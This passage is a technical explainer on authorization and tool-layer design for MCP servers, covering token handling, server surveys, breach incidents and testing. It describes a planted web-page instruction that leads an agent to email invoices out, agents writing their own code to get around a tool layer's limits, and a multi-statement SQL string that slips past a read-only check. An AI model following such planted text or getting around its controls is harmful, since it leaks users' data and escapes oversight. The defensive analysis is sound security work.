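peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, objected that MCP prohibited forwarding without providing a standard way for a layer to authenticate to the API, so that even official implementations couldn't follow its advice. The criticism concerned the version of June 2025. It identifies a real problem, because a developer who may not forward a token and has no standard alternative will probably use a shared key. OAuth does offer alternatives, but the developer has to know about them and the API has to support them.

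### A separate token for each caller

If the layer and the API trust the same authorization server, the layer can use token exchange to get a token for the API that names both Ana and her agent. If they belong to different companies, Ana usually has to approve access twice. Based on the flow that Zhou and colleagues describe, a connection to the invoice service could work like this:

1. The agent's program calls the layer without a token, and the layer responds with a 401 that points to its authorization server.
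2. The program opens that server's login page in Ana's browser. Ana signs in and approves the program.
3. The layer sends the browser to the invoice service's authorization server, where Ana approves the layer. The layer stores the resulting invoice token.
4. The layer's authorization server issues the program a token that works only at the layer.
5. On each call, the layer checks the program's token, finds Ana's invoice token and uses it to call the invoice service.

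The agent never receives the invoice token, and the invoice service can apply Ana's current permissions. The layer may still have to enforce some limits itself. If Ana connects one agent that may only read invoices and another that may also delete them, and the layer stores a single invoice token for both, the service can't distinguish their requests. The layer can avoid this by storing a separate invoice token for each agent, limited to what that agent may do.

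The third step can create another confused deputy. Every program that uses the layer appears to the invoice service as the same client. If the service has stored Ana's approval of the layer, it may skip its consent page next time. An attacker could register a program with the layer and get Ana to open a login link, and the program might then gain access without her approval. The Model Context Protocol requires such layers to record which programs each user has approved and to ask the user about a new one before sending the browser to the API's authorization server. The layer's consent page must name the program, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the response.

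| Design | Whose permissions the API applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | The layer's | The layer must repeat every check for each caller |
| Forwarded token | The caller's | At least one service accepts a token meant for another |
| Separate token | The caller's | The layer must store many tokens and choose the right one |

### Keys for local servers

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server that uses authorization over HTTP should follow the protocol's OAuth rules. Many servers instead run on the user's own computer and exchange messages with the agent's program through standard input and output (STDIO). Under the protocol, these servers should take their credentials from the environment, such as from a variable set when the server starts.

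A local server normally has one user, so it is unlikely to confuse Ana's authority with a colleague's. But its credential is often a long-lived API key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many services don't support OAuth, so users give those services' MCP servers keys instead, and the keys may end up in insecure configuration files. GitGuardian's count of leaked secrets in such files confirms that this is common.

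Hosted products use long-lived keys too. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, can use an API key. An administrator creates the key, typically under a user or service account, and uploads it to Microsoft. Copilot sends it with every request to the plugin's service. The figure does not show how many customers chose this method.

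### How servers check their callers

*Exposed by Design* (2026), an assessment of MCP servers, describes a study by Zhou and colleagues as the only earlier large-scale study of live deployments. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one MCP's opening message, and 7,973 responded correctly. In a random sample of 100 of these, all but one were MCP servers.

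| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The 40.55% is less alarming than it looks because most of the open servers the researchers examined, chosen at random, were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, which its owner had intended for internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The survey covers only the connection from agent to tool layer, so it doesn't measure how many of these servers have an overly broad credential for the API behind them.

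Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register with an authorization server automatically. Some servers let anonymous programs register any return address, and some accepted programs that had never registered. The researchers confirmed each flaw by hand but avoided attacks that would have touched real users' data.

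The 119 servers are not a representative sample. The researchers considered only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. Better-protected servers were therefore more likely to be excluded, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server has a flaw.

In 81 of the 119, the layer also obtained a token for another service through OAuth. These servers could use a separate token for each caller. However, some required agents to connect using PKCE, a one-time secret that ties a login to the program that started it, but didn't use it in their own login to the API.

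### How MCP's authorization rules have tightened

Part of the explanation is that the rules are newer than many of the servers. The directory MCP.so listed 714 servers in January 2025 and 16,098 in July, according to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*. Many developers therefore probably built their servers before MCP required audience checks in June of that year. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes:

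| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, including PKCE |
| June 2025 | Clients state which server a token is for, and servers check it |
| November 2025 | Programs can identify themselves by a web address that describes them, which MCP prefers to dynamic registration |
| July 2026 | Dynamic registration deprecated, and clients check which authorization server sent a response |

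An agent's client may use many authorization servers. If an attacker runs one of them, the client could mistakenly send it a login code from an honest server. The Model Context Protocol's changelog for July 2026 requires clients to compare the server's name in the response with the one they expected. It also forbids them to reuse their own credentials at a different authorization server. But honest servers don't yet have to include their name, and without it the check can't protect the login.

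Existing servers don't follow new rules until someone updates them. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the survey, 46% advertised dynamic registration, which MCP has since deprecated. The rules also mostly concern the agent's connection to the tool layer and don't limit what the layer's own credential can do at the API.

### Supabase's missing support for scoped tokens

When Supabase began rolling out scoped tokens for its API on 10 August 2026, its MCP server couldn't use them. For about two months, anyone who needed the server had to create an account-level token with full access.

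A user could therefore restrict a script that called the API directly, but not an agent that used the MCP server with such a token. The layer forced users to give the agent a broader token than the API required. The soundness test alone doesn't catch this problem, since an account-level token allows the same operations at the API. A good layer must also accept the narrowest credential that the API accepts.

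Supabase extended scoped tokens to its MCP server with the general release on 6 October. Each tool call now checks the token's permissions, Firerun reported, and the dashboard lists the tools each token can call.

The check has to cover more than the tool's name. The execute_sql tool can count a table's rows or delete them, depending on the command the agent sends. According to Supabase, a token needs only read access to the database to use this tool. Queries run in read-only mode unless the token also has write access, so an agent with read access only can use the tool but can't delete anything.

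Account-level tokens still work, so an agent that someone connected in August may keep its broad access until its owner replaces the token.

### Incidents caused by a layer's credentials

Smithery hosts MCP servers for other developers. GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes a configuration bug that let its researchers read sensitive files on Smithery's infrastructure. One file contained an administrative credential with access to more than 3,000 hosted servers, many of which held customers' keys for other services. GitGuardian reported the problem on 13 June 2025. Smithery replaced the credential and fixed the bug by 15 June, according to SC Media, and nobody found evidence that an attacker had used it.

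The bug gave access to files, but the credential's scope determined how many customers were at risk. If Smithery had used a separate credential for each customer's servers, the same file would have exposed far fewer keys.

Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency recommend putting identity checks and logs in a central gateway in front of all MCP servers. A gateway makes the checks consistent, but Smithery shows the downside of centralizing credentials too. A company can put the checks in one place and still give each server its own narrow credential.

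Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchain applications, failed the soundness test more directly. An MCP server in its development environment required no authentication but had administrator rights over a cluster, the group of machines that runs the company's software. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that an attacker entered through a test environment, used compromised machine identities to reach parts of production, and queried a database containing customers' names and email addresses. The cluster would have refused an anonymous administrative request, but the MCP server could make the same request with its own rights.

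A layer can also expose data without an attacker. In June 2025, the project management software company Asana discovered a bug in its MCP server that could show one organization's data to users in another (UpGuard, 2025). Asana had launched the server a month earlier. It kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, so users had to reconnect by hand, according to SANS, a security training organization. The reset meant that nobody kept using a connection made before the repair.

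### Layers that narrow access

A tool layer can also limit an agent more tightly than the API can. Railway's hosted MCP server has a fixed set of tools, which limits the agent's operations in a way the company's dashboard tokens don't. Abdelwahab writes that users also choose which workspaces and projects the agent can reach. These limits work only if the agent can't find another Railway credential.

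Supabase's MCP server takes three settings in its web address. One limits the server to a single project and removes the account management tools. Another makes it read-only, and the third selects groups of tools, such as documentation or debugging. In read-only mode, the server runs database commands as a user who can't write, so the database rejects a deletion however the agent words the command. The server also disables its other tools that make changes, such as the one that pauses a project.

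Supabase recommends the project limit and read-only mode, and its dashboard fills in the settings, but the basic sample configuration in its code repository includes none of them. Without the project limit, the server can reach every project in the account. The settings also apply only to the server address that contains them, so an agent that can edit its own configuration could remove them, but it can't edit the scope of a token.

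Central management can narrow access too. On 24 August, Supabase (2026) introduced a way for companies to control Claude's access through Okta, which their employees use to sign in. Previously, only the owner of an organization could authorize the connection. Now an administrator approves it once, and each employee's calls run with that employee's role. Removing someone from Okta also ends their access through Claude.

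This satisfies the soundness test without a shared credential, but the agent still has all the employee's authority. A database administrator's agent can do whatever the administrator can, so the company needs further limits if the agent's task is only to read.

### When a user withdraws consent

Like a credential broker, a layer that stores a token for each user is an attractive target. In November 2026 an attacker reached some of the credentials that customers had stored with Airbyte, a company that copies data between services. In *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, Tricot (2026) writes that the attacker used two weaknesses related to public endpoints. Airbyte took its cloud service offline, fixed the weaknesses and replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived, narrow ones. It restored most of the service within days but kept its MCP server offline for security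 testing.

The tokens that agents use at the tool layer need protection too. According to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web host, let an attacker read customers' session tokens and compromise 56 of their projects.

A layer should therefore not keep tokens that it no longer needs. If Ana disconnects her invoice agent on the layer's settings page, the layer should:

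1. reject the agent's token immediately and cancel its refresh token;
2. delete the record that Ana approved this program, so that it has to ask again;
3. revoke the invoice token and its refresh token at the invoice service, unless another agent that Ana still allows depends on them;
4. delete every stored copy of the revoked tokens, including those in memory.

If the layer only blocks the agent, anyone who later breaks into the layer may still be able to use its invoice token. If it only deletes its own copy, the token may survive in a backup or a log. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* warns that attackers may obtain tokens that a server has cached or logged. Revoking the token at the invoice service makes these copies useless once the service starts rejecting it. The layer has to do this before it deletes the token, because OAuth's revocation request must include the token.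 If the invoice service is temporarily unavailable, the layer should keep the token only to retry the revocation.

Dhamsania advises that servers fetch credentials when they make a call instead of caching them at startup. If an administrator only removes a credential from the layer's store, a server that loaded it at startup may keep using it until it restarts. Dhamsania also argues that a token in a program's memory "can't be meaningfully revoked", which is too strong, since the API can still reject it.

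Ana might also withdraw consent at the invoice service without telling the layer. The layer's next call then fails with a 401. If the layer can't renew the token, it should delete its copies of the token and tell the agent that Ana needs to reconnect. It must not switch to a shared credential to keep the agent working, because the agent could then read invoices that it couldn't access directly.

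## Tool layers that change what a call does or reports

Suppose a tool layer passes the soundness test, so Ana's agent can do nothing through it that the invoice service would refuse directly. The layer can still offer a tool that does far more than its name suggests, bring together services whose data should stay apart, or drop the part of an error that distinguishes a refusal from a fault. A layer automatically generated from an API description also inherits that description's mistakes.

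### One tool in place of many endpoints

An API usually has a separate endpoint for each operation, so its developers can require a different permission for each. A general tool instead accepts a command or a piece of code. For example, Supabase's execute_sql can run any SQL command, so an agent could use it to read invoices or delete them.

A good reason to build such tools is that they can shorten the API description a model has to read. Cloudflare's API has about 2,500 endpoints, and according to Pinecone, describing them all to a model would take more than a million tokens. Cloudflare instead offers one tool that searches the API and one that runs code against it, and describing those two takes about a thousand tokens.

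The drawback is that the tool's name no longer shows what a call will do. An agent's program can ask the user before every delete_invoice and let get_invoice run freely. With run_sql, it has to ask before every query, ask before none, or work out from the text which queries are dangerous. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, but not an individual call.

An agent can also use a general tool to get around a permission that protects a more specific one. Supabase's apply_migration tool changes a database's structure and records the change in a history. It requires write access to migrations, while execute_sql requires only access to the database. Supabase says models should use execute_sql for queries that don't change the structure, but this is only advice. An agent with write access to the database but not to migrations can't call apply_migration, but it could probably make the same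 change by sending an ALTER TABLE command through execute_sql. The history would then omit the change.

### Two ways to enforce a read-only rule

A tool layer can enforce a read-only rule by inspecting the text of each command and refusing any that would write data. Or it can connect as a database user without write permission, as Supabase's execute_sql does in read-only mode.

ProxySQL, software that forwards queries to databases, inspected the text. OSV's *CVE-2026-48774*, an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes how its read-only tool let changes through. Suppose an agent sends this:

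```sql
SELECT 1; RENAME TABLE invoices TO old_invoices
```

1. The tool checks that the first word is on a list of permitted ones. SELECT is.
2. It searches the whole text for forbidden terms and finds none.
3. It sends the whole text over a connection that accepts several commands at once.
4. The database runs both commands, and every program that looks for the invoices table fails.

Adding RENAME to the forbidden terms would stop this command but not others missing from the list. AWS published three similar flaws in its own MCP servers within five weeks. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) describes a DocumentDB server whose read-only mode allowed two query steps, `$out` and `$merge`, that write their results to the database. In AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), comments inside a command could get a write past the MySQL server's check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes an incomplete list of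 forbidden input in the PostgreSQL server, which an attacker could exploit by planting SQL in content that a legitimate user then submitted.

AWS fixed all three, but it calls the MySQL server's read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says the database user's permissions are the effective boundary. For PostgreSQL, it recommends a dedicated user with permission only to connect, use the necessary schemas (groups of tables) and read from them.

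Limiting the database user's rights works better because the database interprets the command before it checks those rights, so comments, unusual spelling and a harmless first command make no difference. If ProxySQL had connected as a user who could only read, the database would have refused to rename the table. AWS also recommends making the user's transactions read-only, but a PostgreSQL session can turn that setting off, so the limit has to come from the user's rights.

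A check in the layer can also fail to run. Another AWS MCP server runs commands against a customer's cloud account, and the customer can set a policy that blocks some of them. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) reports that if the policy data failed to load at startup, the server kept running and skipped the check on every request. A startup failure like this in the layer would not change a database user's rights.

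A text check is still useful as a second defence, and it can give the agent a clearer refusal than the database would. Neither method limits what the agent reads. If the read-only user can select from every table, the agent can read every customer's records, so the owner should grant access only to the tables the task needs.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Suppose Ana's agent can read her invoices, read web pages and send email. A web page contains a planted instruction to email last month's invoices to a stranger, and the agent follows it. Every call is within the agent's permissions. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison named this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

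No single service has enough information to stop the attack. The invoice service receives a valid token and a request for invoices the agent is allowed to read. The mail service receives a valid token, an address and some text, but nothing in the request shows that the text came from invoices or the address from a web page. Separate tokens for each service don't help, because each token authorizes the call it is used for.

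Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where information came from and where it can go. An OAuth token can carry the authority record but doesn't contain the information record. A service that receives only the token therefore can't check whether the content behind a request should have influenced it.

One tool can also supply two of the three ingredients. A tool that reads Ana's inbox gives the agent both private messages and text from strangers. A tool that fetches web pages brings in untrusted text and can send data out, because the agent can put an invoice's contents into the address it requests. An agent with only these two tools already has the dangerous combination of all three.

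If an agent has six tools that read private data, four that read untrusted text and three that send data out, there are 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations containing one of each. Adding another tool that sends data out creates 24 more. Reviewing each combination is impractical, but removing all the tools of any one kind eliminates every combination.

If the task needs all three kinds, the program that runs the agent can limit how they combine. It records whether the agent has read private data and whether it has read untrusted text. Once the agent has read both, the program blocks outgoing calls or asks Ana to approve the exact message. This rule doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, but it interrupts ordinary work, such as answering a supplier's email with the amount of an invoice.

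The program could instead restrict outgoing messages to approved recipients, but this limit may not reach the API. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, and the system's policy records both conditions. The system then issues a credential that only grants permission to send mail. The mail service checks this credential correctly but would accept any message to anyone. Either the service has to receive the two conditions, or something has to enforce them before the request reaches it.

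Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, an information-flow control system that separates planning from data processing. It tracks which values each tool call's arguments depend on and checks every call against a policy. Such a policy could forbid sending invoice data to an address taken from a web page but allow a reply to an address in Ana's contacts. Someone still has to label the sources correctly and decide which private data the agent may release.

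These limits cover only the calls the checking program can observe. Pinecone describes agents that start a task with a tool layer, find halfway through that it lacks a function, and write their own code to call the API. If that code runs outside the checking program, it can make calls that the limits don't cover. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

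### A refusal that looks like a fault

A tool layer also translates the API's responses. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines two kinds of error. A tool execution error is a result with the `isError` field set to true and text for the model. A protocol error signals a problem with the request itself, such as an unknown tool. The specification lets a client pass protocol errors to the model, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the model never receives them in the official TypeScript library. If a tool layer reports an API's refusal as a protocol error, the model may therefore never receive it.

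Even the right kind of error can lose its meaning. Take the invoice service's refusal to change a locked invoice, which includes a machine-readable mark that it is final:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Content-Type: application/problem+json

{
  "type": "https://invoices.example/problems/locked",
  "title": "Locked invoices cannot be changed",
  "status": 403,
  "final": true
}
```

A simple wrapper might turn this into:

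```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "update_invoice failed"}],
  "isError": true
}
```

The wrapper would return the same text if the service were overloaded and had responded with a 503. The agent can't tell whether to wait or stop. It might delete the invoice and create a new one, which is exactly what the lock should prevent. MCP's structuredContent field can carry the missing information:

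```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text",
    "text": "Refused: locked invoices cannot be changed."}],
  "structuredContent": {
    "type": "https://invoices.example/problems/locked",
    "status": 403,
    "final": true
  },
  "isError": true
}
```

The model reads the text of a tool's result, and the agent's program can act on the structured fields. If a tool declares an output schema, its structured results have to match it, so the schema needs to allow for errors as well as successful results. Supabase's server doesn't send structuredContent, so a program has to extract the details from the text.

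This loss seems to be common. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) caused 21 failures on ten MCP servers and examined what a program could learn from each result without interpreting prose. The structured fields showed in 18 cases that the call had failed, and in 8 they suggested a broad response. They never showed a specific cause or whether repeating the call was safe. The text often contained more information, but a model has to interpret it. The sample is small, and Mehan presents it as an illustration.

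Models don't always interpret error text well. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models a tool result containing a temporary error, to which the right response was to retry the call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then built software that guesses the type of error from its flags and wording and adds a sentence of guidance in a new message. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, a test of recovery from tool failures, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for larger ones.

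A client that was told the exact kind of fault did even better. The API usually has this information at the start, so passing it on is more reliable than reconstructing it later. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and frontier models may need less help, but they still depend on the wording. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that recovery from rate limits rose from 6% to 88% when the error named the call to repeat.

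A layer can misreport successful calls too. If it cuts a list of unpaid invoices to the first 20 without indicating that there are more, the agent may tell Ana that there are only 20. Pinecone's remedy is a note such as "Showing 20 of 1,340 results". *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies 18 reported faults in how software handles tools' responses. Seven involved the size of the response and three poor error reporting. Developers may underreport vague errors because they rarely crash anything.

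### Layers generated from an API description

Many companies publish an OpenAPI description of their API, which lists the endpoints, their parameters and how callers log in. Software can turn this description into a tool layer. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with the descriptions of 77 APIs. Their generator made one tool for each operation, and a person only had to put the credentials in a file. The researchers had Claude call a sample of 2,190 tools and checked the effects.

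The calls succeeded for 1,666 tools, or 76%. Eighteen APIs had failures, and in 15 of them all or most of the sampled tools failed, because one gap in a description usually affects the whole API.

| Gap in the description | APIs | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| Login method wrong or missing | 8 | 416 |
| Server address wrong or incomplete | 7 | 149 |
| Required header or token prefix missing | 5 | 121 |
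| Endpoint marked as public although it requires a login | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong type for a parameter | 1 | 4 |

Some APIs had more than one gap, so the rows overlap. All 151 tools for Stripe and all 81 for GitHub failed because of the login method.

Mastouri and colleagues also built a program that compares each description with the API's documentation and uses a language model to correct it. This raised the number of working tools to 2,063, or 94.2%, including every tool for Stripe and GitHub. Sixteen of its 19 corrections were right. In two of the others, the documentation didn't contain the server's address and the model inserted a placeholder. The program also broke ten working tools by adding login requirements that were wrong or too broad.

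A missing login method is usually safe in itself, because the API rejects the call. The risk is that a developer will stop the errors by pasting a full-access key into the generated server's credentials file. The server attaches the credentials in that file to its requests, so the key becomes a shared credential. The study counted a tool as working if its call succeeded and had the intended effect. It did not test whether the tool refuses callers who lack permission, so a layer could score 100% and still let them delete an invoice.

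Generated layers also tend to expose more of an API's dangerous operations. Mastouri and colleagues compared 42 official MCP servers with the APIs behind them and found that the median server offered 19% of its API's operations. Across all the servers, developers had included about 19% of the operations that only read data but 7% of those that delete it. A generator that converts every operation in an API's description includes all the delete operations too. GitHub's API description alone lists 1,114 operations.

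Software can reduce the number of tools without removing the risky ones. The researchers cut the total from 8,890 to 6,768 by omitting some categories of operation and merging tools that list items with tools that retrieve one. Merging two read operations is harmless, but some official servers also combine reading, changing and deleting in one tool, with an argument that selects the action. GitHub's server does this for notification subscriptions. A program that grants permission by tool name then can't allow reading without also allowing changes and deletions. An owner who generates a layer should remove the tools that no task needs and keep deletions separate from reads.

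### Comparing direct calls with calls through the layer

An owner can find many of these problems by making each call twice, once directly to the API and once through the layer, and comparing the outcomes. This test doesn't need an agent, so its result doesn't depend on whether a model misbehaves. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should cover unauthorized effects that remain possible, not only what an agent happened to do.

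Suppose the invoice service's layer has 20 tools, of which 12 read data and 8 change it. The owner sets up a test account with invented invoices and five credentials: one that can read and write, one that can only read, one that belongs to another customer, one that has expired and one that the owner has revoked. One pair of calls for each combination of tool and credential makes 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, or 200 calls.

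1. For each tool, write down the equivalent direct call with the same arguments.
2. For each credential, prepare a version for the API and one for the layer with the same user and limits, since a token should work at only one of them.
3. Restore the test data before every call. Otherwise the second deletion of an invoice fails because the first one succeeded.
4. Make both calls and record whether each succeeded, what changed in the data, and which error fields came back.
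5. For the revoked credential, repeat both calls until the propagation delay has passed.

The table shows an invented result.

| Credential | Direct: allowed | Direct: refused | Layer: allowed | Layer: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Read only | 12 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Another customer's | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Expired | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Revoked | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

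The owner should start with the 21 pairs in which the API refused the call and the layer allowed it. Twenty of them occurred because the layer checks a token's signature and expiry but not whether it has been revoked, then calls the service with its own credential. The other occurred because the text check in run_sql missed a command that writes.

In two pairs, the layer refused a call that the API allowed. This may be deliberate, for example if the owner turned off two deletion tools. In 47 pairs, both refused, and the owner should check whether the layer's error still identifies a refusal and keeps the reason. In the remaining 30 pairs, both calls succeeded, so the owner compares the data they returned and the changes they made to find differences such as a shortened list or an extra deleted record.

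The test can't find a mistake that exists on both sides. If the read-only credential can also retrieve secret keys at the API, both calls succeed and the pair looks correct. The test also covers only the arguments the owner tries. A test of ProxySQL's tool with a plain DELETE might have passed, even though the tool let through a RENAME after a SELECT. For general tools, the owner should also test commands that hide a write behind a comment or a second statement, but no list of these commands will be complete.

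Testing one call at a time also misses dangerous combinations. Twenty tools form 1,140 groups of three, before counting call order or the tools of other services the agent uses. The owner has to look for dangerous combinations by sorting the tools by whether they read private data, read untrusted text or send data out.

The layer may also behave differently later. The AWS server that skipped its policy after a failed startup would have passed if tested after a normal startup. The owner should therefore also test a restart with the policy file missing, and repeat all 100 pairs whenever the layer or the API changes.
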